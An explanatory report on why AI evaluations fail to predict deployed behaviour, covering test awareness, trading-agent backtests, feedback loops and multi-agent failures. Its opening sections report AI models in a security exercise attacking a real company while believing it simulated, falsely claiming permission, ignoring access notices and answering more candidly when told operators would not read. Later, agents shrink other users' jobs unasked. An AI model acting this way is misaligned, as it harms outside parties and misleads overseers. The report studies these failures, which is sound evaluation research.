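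The internal research model at least checked whether the internet was real, but it concluded that it was in a replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of reruns. In its reasoning, it counted 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate copy of the model counted 66%. The research model eventually recognised that a company was real and stopped.

Opus 4.7 did not make this mistake. When Anthropic interrupted the record to ask, it said that the target was a real company 89% of the time, but it also claimed to have permission 75% of the time. It continued about two thirds of the time, and more evidence that the company was real hardly changed that rate. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a firmer instruction reduced it to zero. A test of whether models can tell real systems from simulated ones would have missed this problem.

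The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit the task when it became impossible, but another configuration error prevented it. It tried to quit seven more times during the run.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faulty test equipment and the models' false beliefs. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. It now describes their reasoning as biased towards continuing the task, and their behaviour as reckless. When asked about possible harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged it in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when told that the operators would not read the answer. A model's written claim that it is in a test or in the real world is therefore weak evidence of how it will act.

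The July account noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped on its own, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The warning was justified, because when Anthropic reran the newest model from the point where it had recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the experiment cannot show how often they would mistake a real system for a simulation. An automated tester was also trying to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised the rates. For these reasons, Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

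Anthropic suggests that one possible cause is its use of simulations in many training environments, which may teach models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. Simulated testing may have the same effect. Anthropic's checks before release had not predicted misbehaviour this severe, and they had never included a security exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution.

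### Making tests more realistic

One remedy is to remove the signs of a test, so that the model suspects a test no more often than it does in real use. In the formula above, q then approaches q′, and the error shrinks even if the model would behave differently in a test it recognised. The nearly equal rates for replayed and real conversations suggest that replay comes close to this for ordinary chat.

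But in that comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a forecast relies on conversations written by another model. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models can tell, when asked, that someone has replaced one of their earlier replies. Of 14 models, only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 remarked on this unprompted. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real conversation explained 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed to other models. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. Neither study shows that these signs make models behave better or worse.

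Testers may also work on the wrong details when they try to make a test look real. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that open models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. If nobody would plausibly assign a task, more convincing file names or emails would do little to disguise the test.

Making tests more realistic can also make them more dangerous. The Anthropic incidents happened because an exercise had a real internet connection, and testers cannot safely give every dangerous task real consequences.

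Even a test that seems realistic could contain a sign that it is a test, which the testers have not thought of. For example, a web search in a replayed conversation might return a page published after the user's message. Testers can remove every sign they know of and confirm that the model no longer labels the transcripts as tests, but this covers only the signs they removed and the questions they asked. GPT-5.4's answers about the programming tasks show how much a model's labels can depend on the question.

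Testers can also run the same tasks with and without a note about testing. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, any sign of a test that they overlooked is less likely to have affected the results. This evidence is indirect, because a model that ignores an explicit note might still respond to something it notices itself.

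## Why do trading results on past data fail in live markets?

A backtest runs a trading strategy on past market data. It uses real prices, so it avoids the unrealistic graphics and overly polite simulated customers that distort other simulations. But it can still show profits that nobody could have made at the time.

The simulator moves through past data, often one day at a time. At each step it gives the strategy the data for that date, fills its orders at recorded prices, subtracts trading costs and updates the portfolio's value. The orders change the portfolio but usually not the prices, so a backtest is only partly a closed-loop test.

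Researchers often summarise the result as a Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns.

A strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average return above the risk-free return (what safe government debt would have paid), divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A strategy that beats the risk-free return by 8 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 16 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The standard error of the annual ratio estimated from T years of data is roughly 1/√T, or 1.0 after one year and 0.5 after four. A strategy whose true ratio is zero therefore has about a one in six chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 1 in a one-year backtest.

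A strategy can also get a high ratio without skill for reasons other than luck. It may have used information from the future, or the model behind it may have memorized data from the period. The developer may have picked the best of many strategies, or the whole market may have risen.

### News that arrives too early

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) introduces rta-bench-1, a backtest in which language models trade 56 large US stocks. One experiment replaced the language model with a simple rule that bought a stock for a day after a headline reported unexpectedly good earnings or a better outlook, and bet on a fall after bad news of the same kind.

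Many backtests match news to prices by date. A headline from 16:05 is then paired with that day's 16:00 closing price, so the strategy can buy at a price set before the news. Wang ran the rule this way on 2026 data, then again with each headline held back until its publication time and each order filled at the next opening price. The table shows the average profit per trade in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

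| | News matched by date | News replayed by publication time |
|---|---|---|
| All trades | +32.0 | −6.7 |
| Trades on headlines published after the close | +103.0 | −8.3 |

The 178 headlines published after the close account for the whole apparent profit. By the next opening, prices had already reacted to them.

Seeing the news early helped only when orders were also filled at the price from before the news. Wang showed two language models the evening's headlines before they decided but still filled their orders at the next opening, and their decisions were no better than without the early news.

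Developers can test a backtest for such leaks. Wang's check replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, then tests whether the agent's information up to that day stays the same. In the 2026 runs, the original version missed three of four kinds of planted leak. The agents made decisions only every fifth day, and none of the chosen days was a decision day, so the check could not detect a leak that lasted one evening. After Wang moved the checks to decision days, they caught all 48 planted leaks.

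Future information can also enter through the list of stocks. The 56 companies are among today's largest, and an equal investment in each would have gained 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. An investor in early 2020 could not have known which companies would be on the list.

### A model that remembers the period

Correct timestamps do not help if the model read about the period during training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The rank correlation between its answers and the real movements was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

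Remembering a period does not necessarily raise a model's trading profits. In Wang's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts for 2022 were no better with the companies' real names than with the names hidden. Across 43 pairs of backtests with several models, real names raised the return by only 1.3 percentage points on average, and the agents' portfolios also moved more closely with the market when the names were real.

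*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect. Li, Zeng and colleagues ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, and compared two half-year periods with similar market gains. The market rose by 13.79% in the middle of 2021, which the model could have read about, and by 13.35% in the second half of 2024, after its training data ended. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51.48% to 62.23% lower in the later period. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, also reports this result.

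Lost memory could explain the drop, but the two periods match only in the overall market return. They may have differed in volatility, in which stocks rose and in how well the agents' usual trading habits worked. Half a year is also short, and an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from it has a standard error of about 1.4. All five agents did worse, but their results are not independent because they used the same model and traded in the same market.

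Li and colleagues found further evidence of memorization. GPT-4o and two other models correctly answered at least 85% of questions about past prices and market events. When the researchers altered the news and prices given to the agents, 69 to 82% of predictions stayed the same. The unchanged predictions could reflect memorized outcomes, but they could also reflect a tendency to predict that well-known companies will do well regardless of the news.

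Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff cannot separate memory from other causes, however many questions a tester collects. A model knows more about the months around its cutoff than about later ones, so its forecasts may get worse with time even if it never saw an answer. When they scored five models only on questions whose answers became known after the cutoff, four still did significantly better on the older questions. A tester making a simple comparison would have mistaken that difference for memorised answers.

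Even a partial memory of the outcome can distort a score considerably. Suppose a model with no memory of an event would give it a 40% chance, and the event happens. The squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls to 0.09, a 75% reduction. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error.

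To measure the effect of memory, a tester needs a further reference. The tester can look for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. The tester can also compare the model with one that cannot have seen any of the answers but whose legitimate knowledge fades at the same rate. Any extra drop in the first model's accuracy then measures the effect of memory. Using such methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that had looked suspicious in the simple comparison. But they could have missed a small effect, and the first method requires knowing the true cutoff date. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which 2026 models' knowledge ended three to six months earlier than their makers stated.

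Researchers can also train a model only on text from before the test period. Ren and colleagues describe one such model, whose trades on news had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two models without the date limit. If the date-limited model was no better at the task in other ways, this suggests that at least 62% and 54% of the other two models' apparent skill, respectively, was genuine.

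### The best of many strategies

A developer may try dozens of prompts, models and settings and report the most profitable. Its Sharpe ratio will be high even if none of them has any skill. Bailey and López de Prado published a formula for the expected size of this effect in 2014, which Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applies to strategies proposed by language models:

expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ √V · [(1 − γ) · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))].

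N is the number of independent strategies and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. With one year of data and no skill, V is about 1. For 100 strategies, the expected highest Sharpe ratio is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5.

| Strategies tried | Expected best ratio, one year of data | Expected best ratio, four years of data |
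|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The right value of N, the number of candidates, depends on how the developer chose the winner. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who tests four prompts with three memory settings and runs each combination five times. Picking the combination with the best average means choosing among 12 candidates, while picking the best single run means choosing among 60. Similar prompts tend to produce similar trades, so the number of independent candidates may be smaller.

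An agent that searches for strategies by itself may run dozens of backtests before anyone sees a result, so it is easy to overlook how many it ran. Gencay's system therefore records every strategy the agent tests. In one experiment, two language models proposed up to 100 strategies each, and the system corrected the results for the number of strategies tried and tested the strategies on later data. None of them passed, but holding a broad portfolio did, so the method does not reject everything.

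Correcting for a lucky choice of strategy does not detect the use of future data. Gencay planted a strategy that used future prices and had a Sharpe ratio of 35. It passed every statistical test for a lucky choice because its profits did not come from luck. Developers therefore need separate checks for leaks.

A strategy's gain in one test can become a loss under different test conditions. In its developers' published results, FinMem, an early trading agent, gained 23% on Microsoft shares. Nguyen and Pham (2026) report in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* that it lost 22% in a later test that used a slightly different period and included trading costs. They consider this consistent with overfitting, or fitting a strategy to accidents of the test data. Because both the dates and the costs changed, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came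 from each.

### Market exposure mistaken for skill

If the market rises by 20%, a portfolio that is half in shares and half in cash will gain about 10% without any skill. Wang separates this kind of return from skill with a regression on daily returns:

return above the risk-free rate = α + β₁ · market + β₂ · size + β₃ · growth + β₄ · momentum + error.

Each β measures how strongly the portfolio follows one factor, such as the whole market, small companies, growth companies or recent winners. Alpha (α) is the return that these factors don't explain.

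Six small or mid-size models from four companies made 91 runs through a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. None had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return. In 2022, each of the six models lost less on average than the S&P 500 fund, mainly because they kept more than half of their money in cash.

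One run cannot rule out skill, because the standard error of alpha was about 7 percentage points a year and only an advantage of around 14 points would have been significant. The average alpha over all runs is stronger evidence, at −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, compared with the 50th for an agent without skill.

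The return from a single run is also weak evidence of how good a model is. Two runs that differed only in random seed had returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

These results apply to general-purpose agents that read public prices and news about large companies. Agents with private data, a tested signal, or a stronger model might do better.

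### What published studies disclose

Readers can correct for these errors only if a study describes what its developers did. Xu and colleagues counted how many of 18 studies of trading with language models gave the necessary information, though some criteria did not apply to every study.

| Information needed | Complete | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| When each input became available | 0 | 14 | 0 |
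| What the model may have seen in training | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How the researchers chose the assets | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| How they chose the strategy, and variation between runs | 0 | 15 | 1 |

Xu and colleagues found no study that corrected for the number of strategies tried. They also asked for separate results from at least two kinds of market period, such as rising and falling markets. They list four studies that met this standard in their text but six in their table.

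The reviewers picked the 18 studies by hand, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field. When a study's reporting is incomplete, a reader cannot tell whether a real trader could have made the profit, but this doesn't prove that the result is wrong.

### When an order moves the price

Even a properly run backtest can be too optimistic if the strategy trades large amounts. A buyer takes the cheapest shares on offer first, then has to pay more for the rest. Traders call this price change "market impact". It is a form of feedback, because the system's own orders change the conditions it trades in.

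A common estimate is the square-root rule:

impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size / daily trading volume).

Suppose a stock has a daily volatility of 2%, or 200 basis points, and investors trade $100 million of it a day. A strategy's expected gain is 30 basis points on each order before market impact.

| Order as a share of daily volume | Impact, basis points | Left of the 30-point edge | Profit or loss |
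|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 10 | 20 | $500 |
| 1% | 20 | 10 | $1,000 |
| 2.25% | 30 | 0 | $0 |
| 4% | 40 | −10 | −$4,000 |

The strategy is profitable with an order of 1% of daily volume but not with one of 4%. A backtest that ignores market impact would show a $12,000 profit on the largest order. Under these assumptions, dollar profit is highest at 1% of volume. If the 30-point edge has to cover both buying and selling, the strategy pays for impact twice and loses money even at 1%.

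The rule is only an approximation. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, note that it ignores how quickly a trader places the order and whether they split it. rta-bench-1 includes a square-root cost and limits each order to 1% of a stock's daily volume, which keeps its agents out of the range where the estimate matters most.

Smaller costs also add up for agents that trade often. Nguyen and Pham calculate that costs of 10 to 20 basis points per round trip (a purchase and the later sale) can cut the annual return of a strategy that trades daily by 25 to 50 percentage points.

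### Replayed orders and simulated traders

A more detailed simulator can include some of the market's response to trades. Balch and colleagues compared two ways to do this in the same software.

Market replay feeds a simulated exchange the real orders from a past day, and the strategy being tested adds its own. In one experiment, researchers replayed an hour of trading in one stock and inserted a single order for twice the number of shares available at the best price. They repeated this 100 times with a purchase and 100 times with a sale. The price jumped when the order executed. It then returned to its original course after a sale, and moved back towards that course after a purchase. The historical traders could not react to the new order, so their recorded orders pulled the price back.

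The other method replaces the recorded orders with simulated traders. The researchers used 100 simple programs that bought or sold at random, guided by a rough estimate of the stock's value. They ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without it. This time the price settled at a new level after the large order, because the programs held different numbers of shares and received different prices, so they placed different orders.

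The two experiments measure different quantities. In the second, the order took every share offered within 1% of the best price, and the time steps had no fixed length in seconds. The experiments still show how much the choice of method can matter. A strategy that depends on the price recovering quickly after its own trades would look better in market replay than among these simulated traders.

No one can tell from a single real order which result is right, because no one sees what the price would have done without that order. Balch and colleagues consider the lasting effect closer to existing theories of market impact. But real traders might not respond the way the simulated traders were programmed to. Xu and colleagues recommend calibrating such simulators against the prices that real orders of a similar size received.

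### Live trading contests

In a live contest, models trade as the market moves. The outcomes haven't happened yet, so they can't leak into the models' inputs or training data. This avoids two of the main errors of a backtest. In Alpha Arena, for example, six models each traded $10,000 of real money.

Xu and colleagues point out that LiveTradeBench, a live contest, uses current market data but simulates the trades, leaving out fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. Even when a contest uses real trades, trading $10,000 barely moves a large market, so a win is weak evidence of how the same strategy would do with $100 million.

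The main weakness is that nobody can repeat a live contest, either to test a model released later or to check whether the winner was lucky. The formula for the best of many strategies applies here too. If six models without skill traded for 50 days with independent results, the winner's annual Sharpe ratio would average about 2.9. Models that hold similar assets would differ less, but a few weeks would still be too short to identify skill.

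*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much luck matters in live trading. It compares identical agents whose schedules differed by 15 minutes. In one pair, one agent lost $88 and the other gained $21. In another, one gained $17 and the other lost $38.

The company DX Research Group ran two large groups of agents in 2026. In the first, users funded 3,505 accounts with real cryptocurrency, and the agents traded 12 highly speculative tokens for 21 days. The median account kept about 49% of its value, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Every trade carried a 2.3% fee, which made this a harsh test. The second group traded mostly imaginary money at live prices. By late July it had lost $217,000, and it would still have lost $148,000 without fees. The simulated trades ignored the effect of trading on prices, so real ones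 would probably have cost more.

Live operation also revealed problems that few backtests include. In one 48-hour period, a software limit left 24 of 35 new positions without the automatic orders meant to protect them from large losses. Agents also crowded into the same trades. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts in the first group bought the same token within an hour. A backtest of one account would have treated each purchase as too small to affect the market.

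These records do not show how much worse live results are than backtests, because Barton and colleagues did not backtest the same agents over the same days. Nguyen and Pham list a Sharpe ratio for QuantAgents of 3.11 in a backtest on US stocks from 2021 to 2023, and of 1.76 to 2.02 in live trading in mainland China and Hong Kong in 2024 and 2025. The two results also differ in market and period. A developer with a record of live trades could get closer to a like-for-like comparison by running the same orders through the backtest and checking its prices against the actual ones.

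## What happens when deployment changes the environment?

A large order moves the price at which it trades, so a trading program can destroy the pattern that made it profitable. Similar feedback happens outside markets whenever users, competitors or other AI systems respond to a new system. Records from before the release can't include these responses because nobody had a reason to respond yet.

The economist Robert Lucas described the general problem in 1976. Economists were using past relationships between quantities such as inflation and unemployment to predict the effects of new policies. The data seemed to show that a country could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But the data came from workers and firms acting under the old policy. Once they expected higher inflation, they would adjust wages and prices to match, and the gain in employment would disappear. Lucas accepted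 that such models could still make good short-term forecasts, but argued that they could not be used to compare policies, however well they fitted past data. A developer who tests a new system by replaying old conversations or prices similarly assumes that people will treat it as they treated the old one.

### A forecast that changes its own outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a mathematical form. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of situations and outcomes that arises once that model is in use. D is called the distribution map. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a case z, its average error in deployment is

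PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

This is the model's performative risk. Changing θ changes both the model's answers and the cases it receives. A test on recorded data captures only the change in answers, because the cases still come from D(θ₀), the distribution under the old model θ₀.

A model is *stable* if no other model would have a lower error than it does on the data that its deployment produces. A developer who retrains a stable model on fresh data gets the same model back. A model is *optimal* if its performative risk, meaning its error on the data that it would itself produce, is the lowest of any model's. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that optimality is much harder to check. A developer can show that a deployed model is stable with data from that model alone, but to show that it is optimal, they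 have to know how people would respond to every alternative.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

- ε is the sensitivity of the environment. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of cases moves by at most ε. The researchers measure this as the average distance that the cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
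- γ is the minimum curvature of the error as a function of θ. With a high γ, the error has a sharp minimum, and a small change in the data barely moves the best model.
- β is a limit on how quickly the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this number is below 1. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

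Suppose a video platform publishes a forecast θ of how many minutes the average visitor will watch a new series, and visitors take a high forecast as a recommendation. They watch 10 + 0.5θ minutes on average, and the error is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Both γ and β are then 2, so retraining settles if the sensitivity is below γ/β = 1. Each extra minute in the forecast adds half a minute of viewing, so the sensitivity is 0.5 and retraining settles.

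Before the platform publishes anything, visitors watch for 10 minutes on average, so the best forecast on those data is 10. Publishing that forecast raises the average to 15. The platform retrains and publishes 15, which raises the average to 17.5. With further retraining, the forecasts rise to 17.5, then 18.75, and approach 20, where the forecast equals the average. If individual viewing times have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the first forecast has a mean squared error of 4 on the old data but 4 + 5² = 29 in deployment, because the average is now 5 minutes above the forecast.

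With a sensitivity of 1.2, the forecasts are 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and so on. Each retraining makes the next forecast worse until the response weakens, which it would eventually have to do because people have limited time to watch.

| Average outcome after forecast θ | Average before deployment | Average after publishing 10 | Where retraining leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no response) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
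| 10 + 0.5θ | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 − 0.5θ | 10 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 10 + 1.2θ | 10 | 22 | upwards without limit |

Data from before deployment look the same in all four cases. A million more records would give a more precise estimate of the 10-minute average, but they would contain no information about the sensitivity, because they all come from when there was no forecast.

A little data from after deployment is much more useful. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to find the sensitivity if the response has the simple form used here. The first three forecasts are 10, 15 and 17.5, so the sensitivity is

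(17.5 − 15) / (15 − 10) = 0.5.

The platform can then calculate the stable forecast of 20 without retraining again. But if viewing habits are also changing for other reasons, the ratio reflects both effects and no longer measures the sensitivity.

### Why a stable system need not be a good one

The forecast of 20 is both stable and optimal, but a stable forecast is not always optimal. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model forecasts the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, and a higher forecast makes "yes" more likely. Suppose the chance of "yes" in one group is 70% without feedback and rises by a fifth of the forecast's distance above 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, which is also the true frequency. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although the true frequency is then only 77%. The optimal forecast has a lower average error because it pushes more people towards "yes", which makes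 their answers easier to predict.

A stable model can even be the worst one available. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) notes that earlier work found cases where the stable solution has the highest performative risk. The video example becomes such a case if the forecast also affects how much visitors' viewing times vary. For example, the average could still be 10 + 0.5θ while the variance is 100 − 0.5(θ − 20)² for forecasts between 10 and 30.

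| Published forecast | Error expected from the latest data | Error in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | | 75.0 |
| 15 | 50.0 | 93.8 |
| 17.5 | 87.5 | 98.4 |
| 20 (after many rounds) | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Each new forecast is better than the previous one on the latest data but has a higher error in deployment. Retraining stops at 20, the worst forecast in the range, because no other forecast does better on the data that 20 produces.

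Prediction error may also be the wrong thing to minimise. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. The bank's forecasts could become accurate and stable even though the borrowers would be better off under a less pessimistic model.

Until recently, guarantees of stability required the environment to respond weakly and smoothly, but many real responses change abruptly. For example, some schools give extra help to students whose forecast chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In a simplified case, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. A developer who retrains on the latest data will switch between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever, and no single forecast is stable.

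Farina and Perdomo prove that a developer can find a stable *mixture* of models for any D(θ). The developer uses a "no regret" learning method, whose average error over time approaches that of the best fixed model on the same data. Choosing at random among the models this method produced gives a mixture that is close to stable. In the example with the jump, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest brings the forecasts close to one half. This mixture is also close to optimal, but every forecast is still wrong by about a half.

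Hardt controls strong feedback differently, by penalising large forecasts during training. If the platform adds θ² to the squared error, retraining settles even with a sensitivity of 1.2. The forecast ends at 12.5 minutes, although visitors watch for 25. Hardt points out that such forecasts can still rank items correctly, which may be all a recommendation system needs.

These methods still require real deployments, because the developer can observe D(θ) only by releasing a model. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number needed to roughly d · log(1/a), where d is the number of parameters and a is the permitted shortfall from stability. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can do much better when a is small. With 20 parameters and a shortfall of 0.01, the formula gives about 92 deployments, ignoring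 constant factors. Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large platform might release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

### When every user has an agent

Feedback is harder to predict when several developers' systems affect the same people. An earlier guarantee for this case requires the squares of the systems' εβ/γ values to add up to less than 1, so it covers three systems with a value of 0.5 each but not four. Farina and Perdomo's result on mixtures also removes this condition, but a mixture that is stable for every developer can still be bad for the group.

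*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups of AI agents that each served one user with a single agent that served all the users. The users had different goals but shared a resource that could not satisfy everyone, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The agents in the groups could message each other. The table shows two of the five models tested.

| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
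|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | value of added code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Fully booked clinic | urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth environment, agents placed group orders and bookings. The single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the groups did.

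The causes differed between environments. With the computing budget, many agents in large groups did nothing. The share that acted at least once fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT and Qwen agents also often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. In the clinic, direct messaging did not reliably help. Opus 5 groups did better without it (81.0%) than with it (69.5%), although agents without it could still read shared patient notes.

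The study is itself a simulation. Language models helped write every scenario, and no real users could notice a problem and change their instructions. Some of the failures also depended on the messaging software. In the group orders, the user's request was sent to the agent placing the order at least 94% of the time, but by the time that agent completed the order, the request had reached its context in only 47–67% of cases. The researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents then honoured the request in 73.1% of these cases, compared with 45.5% in reruns without the rule.

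Instructions also made a large difference. When the researchers told the clinic agents to book urgent patients on the same day and act on information from relatives, the Opus 5 groups succeeded 95.3% of the time, more often than the single agent did without these instructions. The study is therefore good evidence that groups can fail at tasks a single agent handles well, but we can't infer much from it about how often real groups will fail.

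Testing agents one at a time could not have measured these effects. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) demonstrates this with groups of nine agents that shared a resource and could complete up to eight jobs. Each agent's prompt contained a number. In one condition, all nine agents in a group had the same number, and in the other, their numbers differed. Both conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the researchers distributed them among the groups.

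Agents using the model Sol requested one option almost equally often whether their group had a shared number or different numbers, with 160 of 216 requests in one condition and 158 of 216 in the other. But groups with a shared number completed 5.12 jobs on average, and groups with different numbers completed 7.25. The different numbers made it less likely that all the agents in a group would choose the same option. A test that scored each response separately would have found almost no difference between the conditions. The effect depends on the model, because Claude Haiku agents made the same choice whatever the numbers were.

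### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and added to the traffic jams. Waymo published its account of the incident three days later, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. During a large power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day. But many of them asked for confirmation at around the same time, which created a backlog, and some waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked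 during smaller outages.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet of 1,000 cars normally makes 200 requests an hour, and the staff can answer 1,200. During an outage, the cars make 2,000 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 800 an hour. After 30 minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 20 minutes. A test with one car at a dark junction would succeed within moments, and repeating it 7,000 times would not reveal the problem.

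Stopped robotaxis can also block other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, describes this problem and notes that staff may have to free the cars in a particular order. Coordinating this is difficult if the company's software and staff treat each car as independent. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the scale of the disruption concerning.

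The cars did not cause the power cut, so the initial change in conditions was an ordinary distribution shift. The feedback came later, when waiting cars made the traffic worse. Waymo's account does not give the number of requests, the waiting times or the number of cars that stopped. The company blames the gridlock mainly on the outage.

A simulation that included the whole fleet and the staff who answer its requests for help could have predicted the backlog with simple arithmetic. The tester would have had to think of an outage that large and estimate how often the cars would ask for help. Waymo has since given its cars more information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out.

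### What simulated populations can anticipate

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer who knew the distribution map well enough could simulate people's responses and train a nearly optimal model without any live interaction. But finding out what the map is is difficult. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit records, but they programmed how the applicants responded and how strongly. Such a simulation can show what would follow from a response of a given strength, but it can't measure how strongly real applicants respond. The simulated traders used to study price impact have the same limitation.

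Language models could respond without anyone programming the response, but they may not respond as people would. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had AI agents and people play the same traffic game. In each round, each of N players chooses one of two roads, and a road with n players takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. If the players divide equally, everyone takes 60 minutes.

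Fifty GPT-5.4 mini agents chose between two roads each day. They did fairly well when a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, with a typical travel time of 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many others might switch to that road. About 96% of the agents took the other road, and travel time rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a single agent could have cut its time from 95 to 26 minutes by switching, but few did. The pattern lasted for all 100 rounds.

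In groups of 20, people who received the same warning divided almost equally and averaged 61.8 minutes, compared with about 96 for the agents. A city using these agents to predict drivers' reactions to the warning would have expected severe congestion that did not occur among people. The comparison is not exact, because the people earned a bonus for shorter travel times and the two experiments took place at different times.

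The researchers then mixed people and agents. The table compares the measured imbalance with the imbalance predicted if people and agents behaved as they had in separate groups. Imbalance is the average distance of a road's share from one half, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5.

| Agents among 20 players | Predicted imbalance | Measured imbalance | People's travel time | Agents' travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
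| 5 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 61.3 min | 61.2 min |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 57.2 min | 66.5 min |
| 15 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 43.5 min | 80.2 min |

The prediction used real human behaviour and was still wrong, because people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. This is a small-scale example of Lucas's objection. People had first chosen roads in response to other people, and they chose differently when the other players changed.

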